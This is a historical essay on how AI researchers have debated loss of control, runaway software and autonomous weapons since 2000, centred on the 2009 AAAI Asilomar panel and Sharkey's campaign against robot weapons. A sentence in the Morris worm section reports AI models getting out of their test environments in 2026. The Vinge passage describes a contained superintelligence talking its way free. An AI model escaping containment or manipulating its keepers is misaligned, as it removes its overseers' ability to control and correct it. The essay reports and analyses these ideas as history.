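# How AI researchers have debated loss of control and autonomous weapons since 2000

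## The three fears and where they stood before 2009

Since the early 2000s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have publicly debated whether their work could do great harm. They have held panels, signed open letters, answered surveys and, at some companies, protested against their employers' military contracts. Most of the debate has concerned three fears that predate it: that machines will surpass people and escape their control, that software will spread without its makers' consent, and that armed forces will use weapons that choose their own targets.

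Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system they built. In the strongest version, the system is a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, and people lose control because it out-thinks them. Weaker versions require only a machine that acts too fast for people to follow, or one that society depends on too heavily to switch off. Software that copies itself from computer to computer needs no intelligence to spread, and the person who wrote it cannot recall the copies. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The objection to it applies even when it hits exactly what its designers intended, because no person decided on that particular death.

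People can hold one of these fears and dismiss the others. An engineer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still campaign against autonomous weapons. Better engineering would help against a runaway program but could make an autonomous weapon more attractive to an army. The evidence for each fear also differs. Administrators can count infected computers and inspectors can examine a weapon, but before 2009 nobody had anything like a superintelligence to study, so the debate about it relied on arguments and analogies.

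### From Wiener to Kurzweil

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described how this might happen. He attacked the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, pointing out that checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand any machine they made, but worried that they would understand it too late. To stop a harmful process, operators need both a switch and the knowledge that they should use it, and they lack that knowledge when a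 machine outpaces them. For example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

He applied the same point to nuclear war. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive.

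The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing, supplied the argument that later writers quote most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

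A person can accept Good's definition and every one of his steps and still doubt the explosion, because the steps don't determine how fast progress would be. If each machine designs its successor in half the time its own design took, an endless series of generations fits into twice the time of the first, and progress accelerates without limit. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the extra intelligence only just makes up for the extra difficulty, every generation takes equally long and progress is steady.

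Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. The filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

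The first widely known case of a program going further than its author intended was a worm, a program that travels between computers on its own. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released it onto the Internet on 2 November 1988. He wanted to demonstrate security flaws without anyone noticing the program. The Second Circuit appeals court explained what went wrong when it upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if the computer reported one. Because other programmers could fake that response, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received it. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, and copies piled up until machines crashed. Morris and a friend then sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm,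 but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late.

GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, put the reported infections at up to 6,000 computers on a network of more than 60,000. University experts did most of the work to remove the worm, which took two days at most sites. The auditors found that the worm had apparently done no permanent damage, but said that with a few changes it could have done a great deal. Morris had meant the worm to spread, but he lost control of it because he misjudged how fast it would. The same kind of worry returned in 2026, when AI models got out of their test environments.

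Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave Good's explosion a name and a rough date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a government which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed containment, which means keeping an AI system in a closed environment from which it cannot affect outside computers, so that people could examine its results and use them safely. Vinge doubted this would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own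 time, they would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also distrusted built-in rules of conduct, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competitors would build the stronger one.

Vinge also stated clearly what would count against his prediction. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and thought the Singularity might never come.

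Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a general readership. Markoff (2000) introduced him to newspaper readers as "an unlikely prophet" who had broken with an optimistic industry. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines share one dangerous property, the ability to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single replicating machine can become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and regarded runaway copying there as a nuisance that at worst takes down a network, but he was far more afraid of copying in the physical world.

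Joy also took seriously a passage about gradual dependence on machines. He had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before discovering that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In the passage, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide, so the machines never need to seize power. Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up research into the most dangerous technologies, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

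In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about what was feasible but rejected his remedy, arguing that giving up whole fields would push the work underground and leave it to less responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" limits, such as a ban on building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He took some comfort from computer viruses, because defences had developed along with them and, by his estimate, the damage came to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. The comparison works as long as people survive each outbreak and can repair their defences afterwards, as they did after the Morris worm. Kurzweil expected a vastly more intense response to deadlier replicators, but this leaves open whether it would come in time.

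In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gave the most hopeful version of the idea. He predicted that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then redesign themselves faster and faster. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. To make these predictions, he extended exponential curves, mainly the price-performance of computing, which he estimated was doubling about every year. He put the computing power of a brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He said the controversy had by then moved from the hardware to the algorithms.

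Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, so he did not foresee a contest between the two. He answered briefly that a more intelligent AI would protect people from a hostile one. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but complained that Kurzweil had described threats and defences in detail for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not for AI. Kurzweil treated autonomous weapons as existing technology, and listed guiding them among the jobs AI software already did, along with landing aircraft and making investment decisions.

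### Who speaks for the field

AI researchers have no licensing body or register. Some speak through scientific societies such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the most prominent. Others are university scientists, roboticists, or employees of companies that build AI systems. These groups often have different views.

Few of the people who shaped the three fears did AI research for a living. Wiener was a mathematician. Good was a statistician, although IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Joy designed software and microprocessors, and wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Kurzweil came closer, having invented the first reading machine for the blind. Hans Moravec was the clearest insider. He was a founder of the large robotics program at Carnegie Mellon University, and he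 expected robots to eventually succeed the human race.

The same question of who counts as an expert came up whenever a philosopher, a physicist or a campaigner warned about AI and newspapers reported that "AI experts" were worried. People who build AI systems know from daily work how often the systems fail and how far a demonstration is from a product, which is a fair reason to count only them. But building a system gives nobody special knowledge of war, politics or extinction, and builders have careers and funding at stake. Joy similarly thought that public discussion of dangerous technologies was inadequate because there was no profit in publicizing the dangers.

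### The 1975 Asilomar meeting

Scientists usually cite molecular biology as an example of a field restraining itself. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance and splicing in DNA from tumour viruses. Laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment looked, the stricter the physical barriers had to be, and for many experiments researchers were to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. In 1976 the US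 National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and it loosened them in later years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

AI researchers kept returning to this episode. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the Asilomar standards had worked well so far, and the AAAI held its 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI at the same site. The episode appeals partly because the biologists acted before any accident and largely wrote their own rules. Critics have faulted them for writing their own rules, since the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

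Biology in 1975 also had advantages that AI lacks. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, a public funder could withhold their grants, and researchers could test many of the supposed hazards by experiment. Joy recognized in 2000 that companies were developing the technologies he feared, for profit and with secrets to protect, and that checking whether everyone had given up those technologies would require inspection on an unprecedented scale.

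### What an open letter can show

Berg's letter had eleven signatures and halted experiments in many countries. It had three strengths that a letter with thousands of signatures may lack: the signers were leaders of their field, they were giving up work of their own, and they asked for something specific enough that colleagues could tell whether they were complying.

A signature is evidence that someone was willing to endorse a text on a given date. That evidence can be valuable, especially when the signer knows the subject or stands to lose by signing, as an employee does who criticises an employer. But signatures don't show what share of the field agrees. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the text, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been indifferent, had a nervous employer or never opened the email. Organisers decide whom to approach first, and they tend to choose wording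 broad enough for people with quite different reasons to sign. Someone afraid of superintelligence and someone afraid of careless products can both sign the same call for caution. When anyone can sign, the total mixes specialists with everyone else.

A letter from the other side has the same defects, and comparing the number of signatures on each does not fix them. Measuring what proportion of researchers holds a view requires a survey, which puts the same question to a defined group and records how many people did not answer.

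## The AAAI panel at Asilomar, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AAAI, asked a group of AI researchers to study the long-term effects of their work on society, including the possibility that people would lose control of AI systems. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) that the AAAI had paid almost no attention to the ethics or social effects of AI until 2008.

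Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good and remembered him as a funny man who called many of his own thoughts "partly baked ideas", but people outside the field were now studying Good's 1965 paper as if it were the Bible. Horvitz thought that even researchers who found an intelligence explosion crazy or improbable should want to know whether they could prevent a bad outcome. He also wanted to answer the people who were spreading the idea. He told John Markoff of The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. Because such voices were growing louder, he felt that researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later.

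AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about loss of control, and to consider guidelines for research and policies that would constrain what autonomous systems do. It also asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

### Members and meetings

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Almost all were established AI researchers, such as Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind the self-driving car Stanley. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich were also members, and later took public positions in the dispute over superintelligence. The panel did not include Vinge, Joy or Kurzweil, who had done most to make the subject famous.

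In the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, Campbell (2009) wrote that the panel included ethical and legal scholars. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the group as computer scientists and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars for later work. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on machines that make moral decisions, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their own field, machine ethics, had attended.

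The members talked by telephone and email for several months from mid-2008, then met in private for a weekend at Asilomar. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009 and lists 19 attendees. Markoff gave the date as 25 February, but that was a Wednesday. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and partly to recall the biologists who had met there in 1975. They hoped to write a report as crisp and easy to digest as the biologists' had been.

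They also warned against taking the comparison further. The biologists had needed to act urgently, whereas AI had advanced gradually, and its own researchers often called the pace disappointing. The chairs still saw reasons for a study. Companies were using more AI, people were relying more on automation, and programming toolkits were making advanced methods available to developers outside the research community. Some members thought the urgency came mainly from the public, which was reading *The Singularity Is Near* and would soon be able to watch the film.

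### What the subgroups found

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members reviewed popular hopes and fears about AI, earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and research on rules for autonomous systems, including formal versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. They found that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwell on utopia or catastrophe and overlook the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. They thought both extremes frighten people because both involve radical change and, often, loss of control over the machines.

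The panel as a whole was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The members agreed that researchers should look for better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Verifying a program means showing that it stays within set limits in every situation it could meet, whereas testing can cover only some of them. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish different kinds, and assess how likely and how dangerous each kind would be. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", and focusing on shorter-term problems that people could act on.

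These recommendations fit together badly. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it is hard to see how they already knew that the likelihood was low. A sceptic could reply that people can doubt a vague prediction without defining it precisely, and that those who predict an explosion should define it. But Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or time period for "low likelihood", and they left out the reasons they proposed to share. The closest they came to giving a reason was the remark about disappointing progress.

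Campbell reported that the panel's members unanimously considered human-level AI possible in principle, but that their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because they knew of no project that could lead to a system that could improve itself. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research produced what he called "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow thing such as mathematics, and did not aim at general intelligence. Khatchadourian described further doubts about Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Nobody fully understood what intelligence is or whether it has an upper limit. A program that rewrote itself might break down, and a machine might need experience of the world, gained slowly, as well as better software.

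These are good reasons to expect no intelligence explosion within a few years. They are much weaker for later decades, because researchers can start new projects and the members' earliest estimate for human-level AI was 2029.

McAllester's subgroup wanted to reassure people, but he was not reassured himself. He explained his view to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who described the conversation in the blog post *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). McAllester expected two milestones. The first was that people would converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became really helpful. That has since happened. The second, which he called the AI chain reaction, was that a computer would make a better version of itself, which would then do the same. He thought computers might out-think people within a couple of decades and was certain that they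 would eventually.

He later told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable saying with 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years, which felt "like hubris". He could have held this view and still thought an explosion unlikely, since a person who gives it a 5 per cent chance would call it unlikely but might still want a great deal of preparation. In a blog post quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, McAllester argued that it is prudent to think now about "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, because nobody can predict when human-level AI will come. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and thought researchers could use them to test such ideas.

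Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on shorter-term challenges. Its members wanted more research on using AI to protect people's privacy and on helping people and machines work together. They also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, gave China Airlines Flight 006 as an example of a handover that went wrong. In 1985 the Boeing 747's autopilot was compensating for an engine that had lost power. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. The subgroup was therefore also studying loss of control, in a form that engineers had already seen and that doesn't require superintelligence.

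The subgroup also worried that criminals, organisations and hostile governments would use AI. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case yet, but they found it easy to imagine viruses and worms that could learn about a person or an organisation over a long time, through many channels, and then secretly do harm. Panel members gave Campbell the example of a smartphone virus that silently monitors its owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little or no guidance from the thieves. Most researchers thought they could write such a virus themselves. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell said, referring to organised crime.

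The panel recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before anyone had evidence of crimes involving such malware. There was no evidence for an intelligence explosion either, but there the panel mostly recommended reassurance. The members had a defensible reason to treat the two differently, since they could see how to build the malware with existing methods, but none of them could see how to build a machine that would set off an intelligence explosion.

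David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the subgroup on ethics and law. Its members considered systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions or advise people on them, "such as medical therapy or the targeting of weapons". Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, wrote nothing else about weapons in the interim report and recorded no view on whether armies should let machines choose their own targets. The subgroup also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law was adequate.

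The subgroup discussed machines that imitate feelings, and asked what it would mean for people to deal with systems that appear to care about them but don't. Horvitz had designed a voice-based system of this kind that asks patients about their symptoms. Markoff reported that when a mother told it her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." After a demonstration, a physician told Horvitz that the sympathetic response was a great idea, because he had no time for that himself.

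### The New York Times article

Six of the members, with Horvitz and Selman as moderators, presented highlights of the study on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference, in Pasadena. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the session lasted an hour. Tambe and Waltz were among the speakers, but McAllester was not on the programme. Ten days later, before the interim report came out, Markoff's article introduced the panel to the general public.

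Markoff opened with a robot that can recharge itself, computer viruses that no one can stop, and Predator drones, which came close to killing autonomously, though people still controlled them remotely. He wrote that the scientists were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz and Selman wrote of "deep enthusiasm and optimism" among the members and did not mention any proposal to limit research.

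The two accounts agree on superintelligence, despite the headline. Markoff reported that the researchers thought a machine like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. They generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise by itself on the Internet. The accounts also agree that criminals might exploit AI.

Markoff's article and the interim report differ most on weapons and worms. According to Markoff, the researchers agreed that robots that can kill autonomously "are either already here or will be soon". The interim report contains no such statement. Markoff also wrote that the scientists pointed to worms and viruses that defy extermination and so could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. He did not say which scientist made the comparison. It fits the durability of these programs,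 but a program can be hard to get rid of without being intelligent, as the Morris worm was in 1988. Horvitz and Selman mentioned worms only as something that might use AI in future.

Markoff reported that participants discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and service robots as threats to jobs. Horvitz and Selman left employment out of their interim report. Horvitz also told Markoff that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory, which resembles Drexler's old proposal for containment. The interim report doesn't mention this idea, and its main advice about the public was to explain that there was little to fear from the radical outcomes.

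The article and the report differ partly because they focused on different subjects. The article's alarm was mostly about crime, jobs and drones, while the report's reassurance was mostly about superintelligence, so a member could have agreed with both. Markoff had also interviewed individuals, whereas the chairs were summarising a group. A summary tends to tone down the strong opinions that interviews bring out, as McAllester's case shows.

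The panel's instructions probably also contributed to the impression that the scientists were worried. AAAI had asked the members to consider loss of control and possible guidelines for research. Markoff quoted the phrase about loss of control and described the future report as an attempt to assess the possibility. Newspaper readers who learn that leading scientists are considering a danger will naturally suppose that they are worried, even if the scientists go on to find it unlikely. The article's headline made the worry explicit, and other headlines went further. Newser summarised the article under the headline *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans*, although the summary itself described runaway superintelligence as unlikely.

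The newspaper and the panel's chairs both had something to gain from their emphasis. Alarming stories attract readers, and researchers depend on public goodwill. Horvitz wrote in 2014 that anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or even shut down valuable research. The chairs may also have emphasized reassurance in August because of what the newspaper had printed in July, but they never described how they drafted the text. Either account could still be accurate despite these motives.

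Markoff also spoke to Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting. Berg advised scientists to engage the public before alarm and opposition harden. He cited genetically modified food, where people had waited too long and the two sides now "talk right past each other". The panel took up only part of this advice, proposing to reach out early but mainly to explain why scientists felt comfortable. Berg was describing a conversation in which the public might also change the scientists' minds.

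Mitchell changed his mind during the weekend. He arrived very optimistic, thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and left wanting to be more outspoken, in particular about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". The one concern he named was privacy, which belonged to the shorter-term subgroup, so his change of mind does not show that he had come to fear superintelligence.

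### How people responded

Many of the first readers to comment online thought the subject was premature. Strudelkugel's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a post on the technology site Slashdot about Markoff's article, drew more than 600 comments, a large share of them jokes. One commenter attacked Markoff and insisted that nothing in recent AI should worry anyone whose job requires real decisions. Another argued that people give AI human motives because they have watched too many films. This commenter said that a program built to do what people want, which its owners can copy at no cost, would have no obvious reason to fear being switched off.

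The discussion on another forum, MetaFilter, titled *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), had more depth. Commenters mocked the cockroach remark, and one pointed out that urban myths also spread quickly and are hard to control, yet nobody calls them intelligent. Someone who worked in robotics wrote that nothing they had worked on scared them, and that the real ethical issue was the rules for using weapons. In their view, letting a computer decide whom to shoot is still a human decision. A third commenter compared smart machines with "zero tolerance" rules in schools, which let staff expel a child over a butter knife and say they had no choice. This commenter thought people would use machines to avoid responsibility they were already trying to avoid.

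Two others argued about precedent. One noted how recently experts had dismissed aeroplanes, nuclear fission and space rockets. The other answered that in those cases scientists had understood the principle long before anyone built a working machine, whereas nobody could yet describe a route to AI. This was the panel's best argument, but it depends on people being able to recognise the route before they are some way along it.

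Fortnow thought the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". He was more skeptical than the panel, whose members all accepted that human-level AI was possible. He believed that people think in ways that computers never can. Many of his readers disagreed, and one compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

Another of his readers tried to disprove Good's argument and showed why some panel members had wanted a better definition. The reader argued that if machine A can build machine B, A can also simulate B step by step, so A can in principle do everything B can, and B is not more intelligent. But this objection ignores time. If B does in a second what takes A a century, A's ability to do it eventually makes no practical difference. Whether Good's explosion is possible therefore depends on whether "more intelligent"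 means able to solve more problems in principle or able to solve them fast enough to matter.

The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) described the panel's official instructions as more ambitious than expected from Markoff's article, which had made the meeting sound not very interesting. The blogger was impressed that the researchers were taking loss of control seriously. Others complained that the panel had been too calm. On a forum popular with people who feared superintelligence, a member quoted the passage about scientists' comfort and complained of finding nothing from the panel to justify it. Another person emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had shared the reasons for it. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about.

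The complaint was fair. Newspaper readers and conference audiences had heard a few reasons, but a scientific society that tells the public not to worry should publish its argument so that others can check it.

Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, criticised the panel on different grounds, which its reassurance about loss of control did not address. Hibbard, who had earlier found Kurzweil too vague about defences against AI, accepted that people might keep control of their machines but worried about which people would. Machines that obey their owners could put masses of people out of work, invade privacy and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He also feared that if people could buy larger artificial brains, and intelligence brought wealth, nobody would be able to climb out of a lower class.

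### The missing final report

The panel seems never to have issued a final report. Horvitz and Selman called their August 2009 text an interim report and wrote that the panel had not yet issued the final one. Markoff had told readers to expect a report by the end of the year. Three years later the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim text, including the sentence about the final report, as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report, the slides from the IJCAI session and a link to the newspaper article. The panel's successor was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which Horvitz proposed in 2014 because he thought one study could not settle questions like the panel's.

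The 2012 book also carried two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought the interim report reflected the disappointment of researchers who had waited fifty years for a breakthrough and had come to think of AI as a collection of narrow tools. He argued that a breakthrough might still come in the near future and that dismissing the possibility could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He named deep machine learning, which uses many-layered networks, as one promising line of work and linked it to recent findings about the brain. Vernor Vinge, who had named the Singularity, replied more gently. He praised the recommendation to improve collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome, and he saw no need to "cry in the wilderness".

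### Why the mood changed

Selman later remembered the attitude at Asilomar as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." About five years after the panel, he explained in his lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion* why a good fraction of AI researchers no longer felt that way. He recalled that in 2009 most warnings had come from outside the field, and researchers had found them alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. They favoured careful study but saw no great urgency. Since then, progress seemed to have accelerated dramatically.

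He gave machine perception as the main reason. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that another system would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but no system could do that well. In Selman's view, even Stanley, the car Thrun's team entered in a 2005 desert race, had driven "blind". Once computers began to see and hear, researchers could connect perception to the older methods, which made decades of earlier work more useful.

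The advance came largely from deep learning, in which many-layered networks of simple units learn from examples. Selman noted that its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had mostly lacked enough computing power and data, by several orders of magnitude. Many had given up on neural networks, and the field did not predict their success. He took this history as support for Hans Moravec's view that progress in AI depends above all on hardware. He also credited data from large numbers of people, which helped machines learn human concepts, and unprecedented investment by companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu.

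The panel's best-known reason for doubt was that its members had looked at the projects of their day and seen none that could lead to a self-improving machine. This reason weakened when deep learning, an old method that most of them had no reason to watch, transformed the field within a few years. Barbara Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, gave deep learning as an example of the technical surprises the panel had considered. She was a member, so she may have remembered a real discussion, but the interim report does not mention deep learning, and she may have added the example in hindsight. She also described differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control, whereas the chairs had reported overall comfort in 2009.

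Selman did not claim that better perception showed an intelligence explosion was coming, and he still doubted whether machines could master common sense. He borrowed an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but computers then struggled to work it out. Language models have since become good at interpreting such sentences.

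Mitchell had changed his mind again by 2015. He told The New Yorker that if the brain worked by a million separate tricks, human-level AI was still very far away, but that if it relied on a couple of dozen general methods, researchers might already have most of them. He no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were gaping holes in the field's knowledge.

Selman found no agreement among his colleagues on what to do. Containing or banning particular experiments had helped the biologists of 1975, but he thought AI researchers would do better to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second AI system that monitors the first. He believed they could agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but he expected much more trouble restricting the technology inside the drones, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed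 autonomy too.

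## Roboticists argue over machines that kill, 2007–2013

Roboticists had been arguing about weapons in public for eighteen months when the AAAI panel met in February 2009 and barely discussed them. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a judge on the television show *Robot Wars*, started the debate. He became aware of the issue in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009).

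Armies were buying robots quickly. Brookings' *Military robots and the laws of war* counts 150 American ground robots in Iraq at the end of 2004 and about 12,000 four years later. Most of them looked for bombs, and people controlled the few that carried weapons. In June 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots, armed with machine guns, to Iraq, but apparently never used them in action. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) repeats an Army official's explanation that the gun had started to move when it shouldn't have.

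In August 2007, Sharkey raised his worry in a Guardian article, *Robot wars are a reality* (Sharkey, 2007). He accepted that a pilot who fires a missile from a remote-controlled drone has the same responsibilities as one in a cockpit. But he objected to the next step in the military's plans, robots that would choose their own targets. He wrote that these machines were "not bright enough to be called stupid" and called for international law to deal with them before it was too late.

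### Sharkey's objections

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants, whom they may attack, from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) gave three reasons why robots could not do this. Their sensors might detect a human being but could provide little other information. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to put into code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even a robot with good sensors would lack the common sense to interpret what it saw. Sharkey cited the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

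A US Navy engineer, J. S. Canning, had proposed avoiding the problem by having machines attack only other machines and leaving attacks on people to humans. Sharkey answered that a robot can rarely hit a weapon without hitting whoever is holding it, and may not be able to recognise a weapon. He imagined a little girl being shot when she pointed her ice cream at a robot to offer it some.

Sharkey was too pessimistic about some of the technology. Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* reported in early 2008 that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene, and Sharkey thought, according to The Engineer's *The art of war*, that AI was fifty years from reliably telling friend from foe. Deep learning solved the cow problem within a decade. But whether someone is a combatant often depends on what they are doing and why. Sharkey's better examples were insurgents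 burying their dead and children forced to carry empty rifles, whom a camera would misclassify even if it recognised every rifle.

His second objection concerned proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey divided this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and angle that do the least damage. The US military already had software to help with this, which might, for example, find a bomb that kills fifty children in a nearby school instead of two hundred. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey thought a commander who would have to answer for that decision should make it, because there is no unit of measurement for weighing a dead insurgent against a dead child.

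He also argued that nobody could fairly be blamed when a robot killed the wrong people, an argument Robert Sparrow made and which is discussed below. He expected an arms race as well. In a newsletter article, Sharkey (2008) predicted that autonomous weapons would arrive piecemeal and with little warning as components got cheaper. Once the weapons gave one country an advantage, a country losing a war would have every reason to adopt them too. He also feared that governments would start wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died.

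### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought Sharkey's side was comparing robots with idealized soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Many would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed an innocent person. Troops who were angry, or had lost a member of their team, behaved worse.

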